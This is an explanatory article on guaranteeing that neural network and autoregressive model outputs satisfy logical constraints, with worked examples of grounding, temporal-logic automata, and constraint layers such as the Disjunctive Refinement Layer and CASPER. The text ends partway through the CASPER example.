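# Enforcing first-order and temporal-logic constraints on neural networks and autoregressive models

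## What logical constraints say and what it means to guarantee them

A neural network maps an input to an output using numerical parameters that training adjusts to fit examples. A network that performs well on examples can still produce an output that contradicts a known fact about the task, such as labeling a traffic light red and green at once. A logical constraint is a formula that a model's outputs must satisfy. Research on combining such formulas with neural networks belongs to neurosymbolic AI, the branch of artificial intelligence that joins learning with symbolic reasoning. Some of its methods make violations rarer, and others rule them out. Whether an engineer can rule out violations depends largely on how expressive a logical language the constraint requires.

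Neural networks that label road scenes can break logical requirements in most of their predictions. *Machine Learning with Requirements*, by Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues, discusses ROAD-R, a dataset of 22 driving videos of about eight minutes each. Each object can have any of 41 labels, and 243 requirements restrict which labels can go together. A network gives each label a score between 0 and 1 and outputs the labels whose score exceeds a threshold. Across six video models, at least 89% of the predictions broke at least one requirement, whatever the threshold. One model labelled a traffic light red in one frame and both red and green in the next. Even the training data break some requirements, such as the one that no vehicle is both incoming and outgoing.

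### Propositions, predicates and quantifiers

The ROAD-R requirements use propositional logic. A proposition is a statement that is either true or false, such as "this object has the label Red". The connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then) combine propositions into larger formulas. For example, the rule against labelling an object both Red and Green is ¬(Red ∧ Green). An assignment sets every proposition to true or false, and it satisfies a formula if those values make the formula true. With 41 labels there are 2⁴¹ assignments, about 2.2 trillion, and the admissible ones are those that satisfy every requirement.

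Propositions have no inner structure, which makes general statements clumsy. In *From Statistical Relational to Neural Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (Marra, Dumančić and colleagues, 2021), "if Socrates is human, Socrates is mortal" and "if Aristotle is human, Aristotle is mortal" are two unrelated propositional rules. First-order logic splits such statements into objects and predicates, which are properties of objects or relations between them. One rule with a variable then covers both men and anyone else. The quantifier ∀x means "for all x", and ∃x means "there exists an x". The order of quantifiers matters. The formula ∀x (Nation(x) → ∃y CapitalOf(y, x)), from *Grounding Methods for Neural-Symbolic AI* (2025), means that every nation has a capital. If ∃y were moved to the front, the formula would mean that a single city is the capital of every nation.

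To apply this to a neural network, one has to settle what the variables stand for. Giunchiglia, Stoian and Lukasiewicz (2022), in *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints*, a survey of the field, let them range over data points. A data point is one input to the model, such as an image, a table row or a patient record. The survey describes a learning problem as a triple (C, X, Π):

- C lists the input features and the outputs, with the values each can take.
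- X is a finite set of examples, each of which pairs a data point with its true outputs, possibly incomplete.
- Π is a finite, non-empty set of first-order constraints.

Each yes-or-no output becomes a predicate, so Shark(x) is true when the network labels the data point x "shark". Numerical outputs become functions, so constraints can also include statements such as Risk(x) ≥ 0.3. "Every shark is a fish" is written ∀x (Shark(x) → Fish(x)).

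The survey sorts methods into four classes by how much of first-order logic they accept. Basic rules link two labels, as the shark rule does. General rules allow several conditions before the arrow. The third class covers formulas of any shape that use only "for all", and the fourth covers formulas that also use "there exists". Every class except the last includes methods that guarantee satisfaction. For the last class, the survey describes only methods that turn the rules into a training objective or build them into networks whose truth values lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

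### One data point or two

The shark rule has one variable, so each case of it concerns one image. A programmer can check whether the network obeys the rule on an image by looking only at the output for that image. A final layer can also enforce the rule one image at a time, by adding "fish" whenever the output contains "shark". The layer treats every image the same way, so guaranteeing the rule for all images, including those nobody has taken yet, takes no extra work.

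Now take a model that assigns identifiers to records, under the rule that no two records share one:

∀x ∀y (x ≠ y → Id(x) ≠ Id(y))

No single output can break this rule. Identifier 4402 is fine for record 17 until another record receives it too, and a layer that handles one record at a time cannot detect the clash. The system must process both records together, keep a list of identifiers already in use, or compute identifiers with a function that never gives the same value twice. These designs provide different guarantees.

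Rules over pairs occur wherever answers should be consistent with one another. Giunchiglia and colleagues cite a system that judges whether one sentence contradicts another, subject to the rule that if s₁ contradicts s₂, then s₂ contradicts s₁. The network takes an ordered pair of sentences as input, so the rule relates its answers on two different inputs, (s₁, s₂) and (s₂, s₁).

Whether a rule applies to a single data point or relates several can depend on how the model is set up. For example, a patient's risk of developing diabetes within ten years cannot be lower than the risk within five, but Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues point out that separate classifiers for separate time horizons are not guaranteed to respect this. The rule applies to a single data point if one network outputs the risks for all horizons together, but it relates two data points if the horizon is itself an input.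 In the second case, the rule cannot be enforced simply by correcting the output for each data point on its own.

### Grounding, and where it stops

Over a finite list of objects, first-order rules reduce to propositional ones. *Grounding FO and FO(ID) with Bounds* (2014) defines grounding as the task of reducing a first-order theory and a finite domain to an equivalent propositional theory. The naive method puts every combination of objects in place of the variables. "For all" becomes a long conjunction and "there exists" a long disjunction. Over three records a, b and c, the identifier rule becomes

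Id(a) ≠ Id(b) ∧ Id(a) ≠ Id(c) ∧ Id(b) ≠ Id(c)

once one strikes out repetitions and the cases in which x and y are the same record. No variables remain, and a method for propositional constraints can take over.

The number of instances makes grounding difficult, since a rule with k variables over n objects has nᵏ of them (*Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, 2017). The place-name rules below come from *Grounding Methods for Neural-Symbolic AI*, which uses a small geographical dataset with 272 entities.

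| Rule | Variables | Objects | Instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every shark is a fish | 1 | 10,000 images | 10,000 |
| No two records share an identifier | 2 | 10,000 records | 100 million |
| If x lies in w and w lies in z, then x lies in z | 3 | 272 places | about 20 million |
| If x borders y, y borders k and k lies in z, then x lies in z | 4 | 272 places | about 5.5 billion |

Another dataset in the same paper has 40,943 entities, and a three-variable rule over those has about 69 trillion instances. Many instances are true whatever the model outputs, so a program can leave them out. For example, a rule that begins "if x borders y" is automatically true for two places that share no border. Other programs reduce the number further by keeping only the instances that a heuristic marks as relevant. *Grounding Methods for Neural-Symbolic AI* notes that these methods are not guaranteed to preserve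 the information in the rules.

The elements of an infinite domain cannot all be listed. Function symbols can make a domain infinite, since "the mother of" can be applied to Socrates, then to his mother, and so on without end. Marra and colleagues warn that grounding may then give infinitely many clauses. Real-valued inputs also make a domain infinite. For a network in use, the domain of interest is usually every input that might arrive, so a list of 10,000 stored records does not cover the next new record.

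Assuming a finite domain also changes what follows from a set of rules. In an example from Belle (2023), *Statistical relational learning and neuro-symbolic AI*, Bob has a friend who is not Carol, and nobody is their own friend. If Alice, Bob and Carol are the only people, the friend must be Alice, but if there may be others, the friend could be someone else. Belle describes the logic underneath most neurosymbolic systems as "essentially propositional", and gives as a reason that full first-order logic is only semi-decidable, meaning that a procedure can confirm that a conclusion follows when it does but may run forever when it does not.

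Guarantees over infinite domains are still possible. The layer that adds "fish" provides one without listing any images. Such a guarantee has to come from the form of the function, and a suitable form is harder to find when the rule relates two inputs.

### Penalties and enforcement

*The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (Derkinderen, Manhaeve et al., 2025) illustrates the two main ways of using a rule with a burglar alarm that must sound exactly when there is a burglary or an earthquake. In one design, three networks predict the alarm, the burglary and the earthquake. Training penalises predictions that disagree with the rule, but the networks can still make them. In the other, two networks predict the burglary and the earthquake, and the program computes the alarm by applying the rule to their predictions, so the result cannot break the rule. A constraint is soft if violating it incurs a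 penalty, usually in training, but remains possible. A constraint is hard if no output of the system can violate it, given assumptions that one can state.

The semantic loss, a penalty that Marra and colleagues use as an example, shows what a soft constraint does. It treats the network's scores as independent probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the chance that a random draw satisfies the formula. Suppose exactly one of three classes must be true and the scores are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. A draw gives exactly one class with probability

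0.8 · 0.9 · 0.9 + 0.2 · 0.1 · 0.9 + 0.2 · 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.684

and the penalty is −ln 0.684, about 0.38. Training pushes this figure down. Afterwards the formula drops out, and new inputs get whatever the scores give. In return, the finished model runs as fast as it would without any rule, which is why Marra and colleagues find that loss-based methods often scale much better. Logic built into the architecture keeps the designer in control, and a designer can change the rule later without retraining.

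In *Formally Verified Neurosymbolic Trajectory Learning via Tensor-based Linear Temporal Logic*, Chevallier, Smola and colleagues (2025) used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to verify that a loss for rules about the order of events agrees with the meaning of those rules. They generated their code from the verified definitions. This removes errors in translating the rules into a loss, but it does not make the rules hard constraints, so we still have to measure whether a trained network obeys them on new inputs.

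### Rules about order

So far an output has been something that arrives all at once. An autoregressive model produces a sequence one element at a time, each conditioned on the earlier ones. By the chain rule of probability, its probability for a whole sequence is a product:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

In a language model the elements are tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a special token marks the end. At each step the model computes one factor of the product, a distribution over the next token. Constraining generation is difficult largely because a rule such as "the text must mention a cat" applies to the finished text, and no single factor is enough to determine whether that text will comply.

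Rules about sequences need words for "before", "after" and "until". Linear temporal logic supplies them. Computer scientists first proposed it for specifying concurrent programs, and its standard form describes sequences that never end. Texts and plans do end, and for them there is LTLf, linear temporal logic over finite traces. A trace is a finite sequence of steps, each described by the set of propositions true at it. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, a paper from 2013, build formulas from propositions a with this grammar:

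φ ::= a | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | X φ | φ U φ

Number the steps from 0 to last. The meaning of a formula at step i is then as follows.

- a is true if a belongs to the set of propositions at step i.
- ¬φ is true if φ is not, and φ ∧ ψ is true if both parts are.
- X φ ("next") is true if i < last and φ is true at step i + 1.
- φ U ψ ("until") is true if there is a step j, with i ≤ j ≤ last, at which ψ is true, and φ is true at every step k with i ≤ k < j.

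A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 0. The two abbreviations used most in practice are F φ ("eventually"), which stands for true U φ, and G φ ("always"), which stands for ¬F ¬φ.

Consider a program that works on one file and leaves this trace:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True propositions | none | open | write, close | open |

The formula ¬write U open means that the program opens the file at some point and does not write before then. The trace satisfies it with j = 1, because "open" is true at step 1 and "write" is false at step 0, the only earlier step. The formula G(open → F close) means that whenever the program opens the file, it closes it at the same step or later. The program closes the file at step 2 after opening it at step 1, but it opens the file again at step 3, the last step, and never closes it, so the formula is false. Adding a fifth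 step at which the program closes the file would make it true.

Under the definition above, X φ is false at the last step whatever φ is, so G(request → X reply) fails if the final step contains a request. A weaker version of "next", true by default when there is no next step, would let that trace pass. Papers also define "until" differently. Chevallier and colleagues do not require its second part ever to happen, so a program that never opens the file and never writes would satisfy ¬write U open in their notation but not in De Giacomo and Vardi's.

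### Automata, broken rules and dead ends

To enforce a temporal rule during generation, one needs to know at each step where the partial sequence stands. A deterministic finite automaton, or DFA, keeps track of this. It has finitely many states, starts in one of them, moves to exactly one next state for each step it reads, and accepts the sequence if it finishes in an accepting state. For every LTLf formula there is a DFA that accepts exactly the traces that satisfy the formula. This one belongs to ¬write U open:

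| State | Step with "open" | Step with "write" but not "open" | Step with neither | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting (start) | go to Done | go to Dead | stay | no |
| Done | stay | stay | stay | yes |
| Dead | stay | stay | stay | no |

On the trace above, the automaton stays in Waiting at step 0, moves to Done at step 1 and remains there. If the program had written at step 0, the automaton would have moved to Dead and could never have left. A dead end is a partial output that cannot satisfy the constraint however it is continued. *TRIDENT* (Collura, Tit and colleagues, 2025), a paper on generating text under LTLf rules, uses the term "deadlock state" for a non-accepting state from which no accepting state is reachable.

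Waiting and Dead are both non-accepting, but they stand for different failures. The part of the formula that forbids early writing is a safety rule, so a violation happens at an identifiable step and no later step can repair it. The part that requires an opening is an obligation to be met before the trace ends. No single step violates it, so its failure is established only at the end. The two quantifiers differ in the same way, since one counterexample refutes "for all", while "there exists" is false only when every candidate has failed. A filter that blocks forbidden steps is enough to enforce a pure safety rule such as G ¬write, but enforcing an obligation also requires control over when the sequence stops.

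A program can reach a dead end before it breaks any rule. Suppose the program must close the file before the end and must never close it after archiving it. If it archives the file while it is open, it has broken neither rule yet, but no continuation satisfies both. A length limit can create more dead ends. In an example from Collura and colleagues, a text must contain the words "cat" and "politician" before its end marker. With one token for "cat", three for "politician" and one for the marker, the shortest completion from the start takes five tokens. A model that has written neither word and has four tokens left cannot satisfy the constraint, although the DFA still has a path to acceptance.

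A temporal formula can mean different things on infinite and finite traces. On an infinite trace, G F φ means that φ is true infinitely often. De Giacomo and Vardi show that on a finite trace, G F φ and F G φ both mean only that φ is true at the last step.

### What automata add and what they cost

LTLf formulas translate directly into first-order logic. G(open → F close) becomes

∀x (open(x) → ∃y (x ≤ y ∧ close(y)))

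The variables in this formula range over positions in one sequence, whereas those in the shark rule range over data points. Citing earlier theorems, De Giacomo and Vardi state that LTLf can express exactly what first-order logic can over the positions of a finite sequence. Both have the same expressive power as star-free regular expressions, which are built from choice, concatenation and complement, without unrestricted repetition. *On the Translation of Automata to Linear Temporal Logic* (2022) credits the link between first-order logic and star-free expressions on finite words to McNaughton and Papert.

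The translation also shows that LTLf has no variables for files, because its predicates apply only to positions. Expressing "the program must later close every file it opens" therefore requires a separate copy of the formula, with its own propositions, for each file. This is grounding again, and it works only if the files form a finite list known in advance.

DFAs can express more than LTLf. For example, a DFA with two states can check that a sequence contains an even number of a's by switching states at every a. No LTLf formula can express this property, because first-order logic over positions cannot express counting modulo two. De Giacomo and Vardi give the example of sequences of even length. They propose an extension, LDLf, which adds regular expressions to the temporal operators and can express everything a DFA can. In the worst case, deciding whether some trace satisfies a given formula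 is no harder for LDLf than for LTLf.

The main drawback of automata is their size. De Giacomo and Vardi convert a formula to a DFA in two stages in *Synthesis for LTL and LDL on Finite Traces*. They first build a nondeterministic automaton, which may have several possible next states. Each of its states is a set of subformulas that the rest of the trace must still satisfy, so a formula of size n can produce roughly 2ⁿ states. They then make the automaton deterministic by turning sets of those states into single states, which raises the bound to 2 to the power 2ⁿ. For n = 5 that is about 4.3 billion states, and for n = 6 about 18 billion billion.

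These are worst cases, and the automaton above has only three states, but better engineering cannot always remove the growth. *Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces* (2023) proves that a double-exponential blow-up is unavoidable for a related class of automata, which check that every prefix of a sequence satisfies the formula. Writing rules that look only backwards in time can limit the growth. *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024) states that a logic with only past operators defines the same properties as LTLf and needs a DFA of only single-exponential size, but converting an existing LTLf formula into it can itself be exponential. Practical tools also shrink automata as they build them, which *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (2026) reports can drastically speed up the related task of synthesis.

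### Four meanings of "guaranteed"

Papers that promise guaranteed satisfaction do not all promise the same thing.

A guarantee may cover every possible input. *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) calls a model compliant with a set of constraints if its outputs satisfy them for every input. For rules about one data point, such as arithmetic relations between the columns of a table row, a suitable final layer can guarantee this. For a rule about pairs of data points, the same guarantee requires any two inputs to receive compatible outputs, even if they are submitted years apart.

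A weaker guarantee for such rules covers only a finite set of outputs produced together. For example, a system that assigns identifiers to any 500 records in one pass can ensure that all 500 identifiers differ, but the next pass may reuse some of them.

For autoregressive models, the guarantee is usually that each generated sequence satisfies the formula, with no constraints between sequences. The guarantee is also conditional. For example, Collura and colleagues, who use a DFA to steer the search for likely text, prove that their method returns a satisfying sequence if one exists within the maximum length.

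Finally, a guarantee may hold relative to a model of the outside world. In De Giacomo and Vardi's synthesis problem, the system controls some propositions, its environment controls the rest, and the task is to find a strategy that satisfies the formula whatever the environment does. Some formulas have no such strategy. For example, a program can request that a disk save a file, but if the disk can fail every time, no strategy ensures F saved. Planners therefore add a description of how the world can respond, and the guarantee holds only for the responses in that description. If a robot's wheels slip in a way the description omits, the guarantee does not apply, even if the proof is sound.

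In all four senses, the guarantee covers validity, not correctness. A classifier that never outputs any label obeys "every shark is a fish". A vision model that gives a green light only the label red satisfies the rule against two colours, because the rule constrains only the labels. *CASPER* reports results for a network that looks at an image of a 30×30 grid of terrain and predicts the path with the lowest total terrain weight from one corner to the opposite one. Without constraints, 6.4% of its paths were valid and 5.1% had the lowest weight. With the constraint layer of Konathala and colleagues, every path was valid and 12.1% had the lowest weight.

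## Linear arithmetic rules on a single table row: the Disjunctive Refinement Layer

Synthetic tables stand in for real records that are scarce or private. A table generator is a neural network that turns random noise into rows resembling those of a real table. These rows often violate simple arithmetic rules, for example by giving a patient a maximum hemoglobin level below the minimum. *Beyond the Convexity Assumption* (Stoian and Giunchiglia, 2025) presents the Disjunctive Refinement Layer, a final layer that corrects each generated row to satisfy every rule in a given list. Each rule concerns a single row, so the layer can guarantee the rules for every row the generator produces.

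### What "or" does to the allowed region

The rules are formulas of quantifier-free linear real arithmetic. Their building blocks are linear inequalities, which compare weighted sums of columns with constants, and "and", "or" and "not" combine these. The rule "if a + b exceeds 10, then c − d is below 5" becomes

(a + b ≤ 10) ∨ (c − d < 5)

Any formula in this language can be rewritten as a list of such "or" statements that must all hold. The layer handles strict inequalities with a small margin ε, so c − d < 5 becomes c − d ≤ 5 − ε. The language has no products of columns, so it cannot express "subtotal = unit price × quantity".

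If the inequalities are joined only by "and", the allowed region is convex, meaning that every point on a straight line between two allowed rows is also allowed. Once the other columns are fixed, the allowed values of a column form a single interval from a lower bound l to an upper bound u. A program can then clamp a generated value x by computing min(max(x, l), u). In *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?*, Stoian, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2024) built a layer that clamps one column at a time and proved that its output always satisfies the inequalities.

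A rule containing "or" can make the allowed region non-convex. Under the rule above, a row with a + b = 10 and c − d = 8 is allowed, and so is one with a + b = 14 and c − d = 4, but the row halfway between them, with a + b = 12 and c − d = 6, is forbidden. The region can also split into separate pieces, as with "the dose is at most 10 mg or at least 20 mg". Clamping to the overall range would leave a forbidden dose of 14 mg unchanged. The layer must move it either down to the lower piece or up to the higher one, and the right direction can depend on other rules.

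The earlier *MultiplexNet* (Hoernle, Karampatsis and colleagues, 2021) gives the network a separate output transformation for each alternative. For x ≥ 2 ∨ x ≤ −2, one transformation is g(x) + 2 and the other is −g(−x) − 2, where g is a non-negative function. The network learns which to use, and either choice satisfies the rule. However, the transformations also change values that were already valid. The first turns a raw output of 5 into about 7, and the network has to learn to compensate. The method also needs the rules as one list of complete alternatives, and ten rules with two options each can produce 1,024.

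### Repairing a row by hand

Consider a table of prescriptions with three columns: the lowest suitable dose L, the highest suitable dose H and the prescribed dose D, all in milligrams. The rules are:

1. D ≥ L
2. D ≤ H
3. D ≤ 10 ∨ D ≥ 20

The layer needs an order for the columns, here L, H, D. It settles the values in that order and never returns to an earlier column, so its earlier choices can leave a later column with no valid value. For example, if it settled on L = 12 and H = 16, no value of D would satisfy all three rules. Every rule involves D, so the layer can't detect this problem from the rules as written when only L and H are set.

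To prevent this, the layer eliminates the columns in reverse order before training starts. The basic step is Fourier–Motzkin elimination, a classical method for systems of inequalities: D ≥ L and D ≤ H together imply L ≤ H, which no longer mentions D. Stoian and Giunchiglia extend the step to rules with "or". They combine a lower bound from one rule with an upper bound from another and carry the remaining alternatives along:

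- Rules 1 and 2 give L ≤ H.
- Rules 1 and 3 give L ≤ 10 ∨ D ≥ 20.
- That result and rule 2 give L ≤ 10 ∨ H ≥ 20.

A suitable D exists exactly when L ≤ H and (L ≤ 10 ∨ H ≥ 20). The layer then eliminates H. Both conditions only bound H from below, so a large enough H always exists, and L needs no rule of its own.

Now suppose the generator produces L = 12, H = 16 and D = 14.

- No rule restricts L alone, so it stays at 12.
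- H must be at least 12 and, because L exceeds 10, at least 20. The layer moves it from 16 to 20.
- D must lie between 12 and 20 and outside the gap between 10 and 20. Only 20 qualifies, so the layer moves D from 14 to 20.

The repaired row is (12, 20, 20). In other rows, the allowed values of D form several intervals. With L = 5 and H = 30, the allowed doses are 5 to 10 and 20 to 30, so the layer replaces a generated dose of 16 with 20, the nearest allowed value. With H = 18, a dose of 20 would break rule 2. The layer uses only endpoints that satisfy all the rules, so it replaces 16 with 10.

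The column order affects the result. If D came first, the layer would lower D from 14 to 10 and L from 12 to 10, and leave H at 16. This would give the row (10, 16, 10), with changes adding up to 6 instead of 10. Stoian and Giunchiglia prove that the output satisfies the rules for any row and any column order, provided there are finitely many rules and some row satisfies them all. They also prove that each column ends up as close to its generated value as the rules and the columns before it permit, so the first column is limited only by the rules.

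The elimination detects when no row can satisfy all the rules. Its main weakness is that the number of derived rules can grow faster than any polynomial in the number of original rules. However, the elimination runs only once, and the layer is an ordinary part of the network, so training can adjust the generator through it.

### Violations and usefulness in practice

Stoian and Giunchiglia added the layer to five generators: WGAN, TableGAN, CTGAN, TVAE and GOGGLE. Their five datasets covered phishing websites, cervical cancer risk, two kinds of consumer credit, and house prices. Three datasets came with rules. For the cervical cancer and house-price data, they wrote rules themselves and kept those that every real row satisfied. One house-price rule requires the price to exceed $400,000 if the zip code is 98004 or 98005.

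The table gives the lowest and highest percentages, across the five generators, of generated rows that broke at least one rule. The 2024 layer enforced only the rules without "or".

| Dataset | Columns | Rules | No layer | 2024 layer | Disjunctive Refinement Layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing websites | 64 | 18 | 7.3–22.8% | 3.6–8.9% | 0% |
| Cervical cancer | 36 | 12 | 16.9–78.5% | 8.4–55.7% | 0% |
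| Loans | 29 | 16 | 7.1–70.4% | 2.6–81.9% | 0% |
| Credit lines | 24 | 12 | 44.9–80.6% | 0–26.6% | 0% |
| House prices | 20 | 13 | 100% | 2.6–100% | 0% |

Without a layer, more than half the rows were invalid in 13 of the 25 combinations of generator and dataset. GReaT, a generator built on a language model, broke rules in 98% of its rows for the cervical cancer data, the smallest dataset.

A simpler way to get valid rows is to discard invalid ones and draw again. On the house-price data, this produced no usable table within 24 hours because every row was invalid. On the other datasets, generating 1,000 rows this way took 0.37 to 1.54 seconds on average, compared with 0.10 to 0.22 seconds with the layer. Discarding rows also distorts the data, since some kinds of row are invalid more often than others.

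To find out whether valid rows are also more useful, the researchers trained classifiers on synthetic rows and tested them on real ones. They report the F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, and the area under the ROC curve (AUC). AUC measures how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones, and guessing gives 0.5. The largest gains came from GOGGLE on the cervical cancer data, where adding the layer raised F1 from 0.039 to 0.253 and AUC from 0.549 to 0.758. GOGGLE's original data were almost useless for this task, which left a lot of room for improvement. Classifiers trained on the real data had an F1 of 0.529 and an AUC of 0.948.

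Most gains were smaller. F1 rose in 19 of the 20 classification comparisons, by at least 3.5 points in just over half of them, and fell for TableGAN on the cervical cancer data. The researchers tried three column orders for each generator and reported the best, so part of the gain may come from that choice. The house-price results are weak evidence of usefulness because the average prediction error was about $547,600, changed by at most about $15, and was practically the same after training on real data.

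The comparison with the 2024 layer isolates the effect of the rules with "or". F1 was higher with the newer layer in 13 of 20 comparisons, but the area under the curve did not differ significantly. The richer rule language therefore mainly improves validity and only modestly improves usefulness.

### Moving all columns at once

Adjusting columns one at a time can change a row more than necessary, as it did in producing (12, 20, 20). In *DisjunctiveNet*, Pal and Li (2026) instead look for the valid output with the smallest total change across all columns, which doesn't require choosing a column order. For the prescription above, that output is (10, 16, 10).

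They find it with linear programming, which minimizes a weighted sum subject to linear inequalities and can't directly handle "or". In their example, the allowed values are 0 to 3 and 7 to 10, and the network outputs 4.5. Filling the gap between the two ranges would allow everything from 0 to 10, including 4.5. So they first add a second coordinate, the distance from the network's output, which puts 3 at height 1.5 and 7 at height 2.5. They then fill the gap in two dimensions. The lowest point of the filled region is the corner at 3, which is a valid output.

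The guarantee requires a solver that returns corner solutions. If the network had output 5, 3 and 7 would both be at distance 2, and every point on the line between them, including the invalid 5, would tie for the lowest objective value. The guarantee also requires the rules that apply to an input to be compatible. When they conflict, the layer returns the network's output unchanged.

The exact method needs a lot of computation because it lists every combination of alternatives. With ten active two-way rules, the linear program had 7,174 variables and took 0.92 seconds per output. A version that treats each rule separately needs less computation but loses the guarantee. Enforcing the rules does not always improve accuracy. When Pal and Li classified blood cells using rules about marker genes, the exact layer raised the F1 score from 0.23 to 0.33 with 12 training cells but lowered it from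 0.71 to 0.67 with 469.

*CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) guarantees that a network's output satisfies any number of linear inequalities joined by "and", with coefficients that may depend on the network's input. If an output breaks an inequality, the layer tries moving it onto the boundaries of different subsets of the inequalities. Among the resulting points that satisfy every inequality, it keeps the one nearest the original output. With m inequalities, there can be up to 2ᵐ − 1 subsets to try. In one test, a simulated robot had to avoid polygonal obstacles. Being outside a polygon means being beyond at least one of its edges, which is an "or", so the researchers replaced it with a single, stricter inequality. The robot then broke no constraints, whereas a network trained with penalties broke 2.6% of them.

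### Rules between rows

All these layers correct each output separately, which matches how the field usually defines its task. *A Survey on Deep Learning Approaches for Tabular Data Generation* (Stoian, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz, 2025) describes a table as a collection of independent draws from one distribution. Of the 35 methods in its overview, only the 2024 layer and the Disjunctive Refinement Layer guarantee that generated rows satisfy domain rules.

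Such layers therefore cannot enforce uniqueness. If a generator draws 1,000 identifiers independently from a million equally likely ones, the chance of at least one repeat is about 39%.

The layer is also not well suited to forbidding identifiers already in use. The Disjunctive Refinement Layer can exclude a whole-number identifier such as 4402 with the rule Id ≤ 4401 ∨ Id ≥ 4403. But every new row would add a rule, and the layer prepares its rules once, before training.

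A foreign key is a column whose values must appear as identifiers in another table. For example, every order must name an existing customer:

∀x (Order(x) → ∃y (Customer(y) ∧ CustomerId(x) = Id(y)))

If the customer table is already fixed, grounding the rule over its identifiers turns it into a condition on each order separately. A row-by-row layer could then enforce it, although moving an invalid identifier to the nearest valid one would assign the order to an arbitrary customer. If the system generates both tables together, the identifiers do not exist in advance, so it has to coordinate the two tables.

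Recent work on table generators still omits these rules. In *Constraint-Aware Synthetic Tabular Data Generation via Inter-Column Constraint Discovery with LLM Agents*, Zhao, Guan and Liu (2026) use language models to propose rules, check them against the real table and repair generated rows that break them. After repair, they measured no violations of the rules they applied, including equations with products, but none of their rules compare records. They exclude uniqueness and keys across tables, and note that SDV, a software package for synthetic data, supports both. Within one generated database, ordinary code can guarantee such rules without learning by numbering customers sequentially and choosing each order's customer from the numbers already issued.

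Generators of network traffic must satisfy rules that span several records, because the packets of a connection depend on one another. A TCP connection opens with a fixed exchange of packets called a handshake, and sequence numbers must then continue from one packet to the next. Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2025), in *Making Logic a First-Class Citizen in Generative ML for Networking*, found that the generator NetDiffusion often breaks both rules, even though it tries to correct its output afterwards. If the correction fails after a few attempts, NetDiffusion keeps the invalid output.

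Their own system, NetNomos, enforces rules during generation. A language model writes the records token by token. Before each token, an SMT solver, a program that decides whether formulas over numbers and similar data can be satisfied, rules out choices that would lead to a violation. The rules can use "for all" and "there exists" over a limited window of records or time steps. For example, one rule requires that if a network link was congested during a window, traffic reached at least half the link's capacity at some step within it. Because the window is finite and each field has finitely many values, the system can ground every rule exactly. Hè and colleagues call this guarantee strict, but it covers only the window. To ensure that no identifier repeats anywhere in a recording, the window would have to span the whole recording.

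## Rules linking many inputs in one prediction: CASPER

A layer that corrects table rows one at a time cannot stop two rows from receiving the same identifier. A layer can enforce a rule that spans several items if the network predicts them together. CASPER, by Konathala and colleagues, is built for this setting. The network scores the possible values of each output in a fixed list, such as the digits in the 81 cells of a Sudoku or the successive squares of a route, and CASPER adjusts the scores so that the top choices jointly satisfy the rules.

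### From a rule about images to a list of clauses

Suppose the cells of a Sudoku are images of handwritten digits. The rule for rows is first-order, with variables that range over images:

∀x ∀y (SameRow(x, y) ∧ x ≠ y → Digit(x) ≠ Digit(y))

A board has 81 cells in known positions, so grounding can replace x and y with particular cells. Each row contains 36 pairs of cells, and each pair yields nine propositional rules, one per digit, such as "cells 1 and 2 are not both 5". Rows, columns and boxes together give 810 distinct pairs and 7,290 rules. For the first row, "every row contains a 7" becomes "cell 1 is a 7, or cell 2 is a 7, ..., or cell 9 is a 7".

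This works because the network takes the whole board as a single data point. The rules hold for every board it might receive, but they cannot link one board to another, and a larger board needs a new list of rules.

CASPER takes its rules as signed clauses. The expression S : Y means that output Y takes a value in the set S, and a signed clause joins such expressions with "or". "Cells 1 and 2 are not both 5" becomes

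{1,2,3,4,6,7,8,9} : Y₁ ∨ {1,2,3,4,6,7,8,9} : Y₂

A set of signed clauses can express any propositional rule about these outputs. The more common encoding uses nine yes-or-no variables for each cell and needs extra rules requiring exactly one of them to be true.

### Resolving clauses to avoid dead ends

A miniature puzzle shows how the layer works. Three cells A, B and C form a row, each holds a digit from 1 to 3, and all three digits must differ. A further rule says that C is not 3. The network gives these scores:

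| Digit | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The top choices are 1, 2 and 1, so A and C clash. Suppose a program fills the cells in the order A, B, C and checks only the original rules. It accepts 1 for A and 2 for B, which leaves only 3 for C, but C cannot be 3.

The Disjunctive Refinement Layer avoids such dead ends in table rows by eliminating columns in reverse order before training. CASPER does the same for outputs with finitely many values, using signed resolution. This rule takes two clauses about the same output Y and intersects their sets:

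from S : Y ∨ φ and S′ : Y ∨ φ′, derive (S ∩ S′) : Y ∨ φ ∨ φ′

Here φ and φ′ stand for the rest of each clause. Two of the clauses about C are:

- "A and C are not both 1": {2,3} : C ∨ {2,3} : A
- "B and C are not both 2": {1,3} : C ∨ {1,3} : B

The sets for C have only 3 in common, so the result is

{3} : C ∨ {2,3} : A ∨ {1,3} : B

In words, if A is 1 and B is 2, then C must be 3. Resolving this with {1,2} : C, the rule that C is not 3, leaves an empty set for C. No value belongs to an empty set, so C drops out:

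{2,3} : A ∨ {1,3} : B

This new clause forbids A = 1 with B = 2, the combination that led to the dead end. By symmetry, another derived clause forbids A = 2 with B = 1. The program then eliminates B in the same way, which places no restriction on A. This compilation happens once, before the layer processes any input.

### One pass of corrections

The layer now goes through the cells in order. The top choice for A is 1, which is allowed, so A's scores stay the same. B cannot be 1 because A is, and the derived clause excludes 2. That leaves only 3, although the network scores 2 higher.

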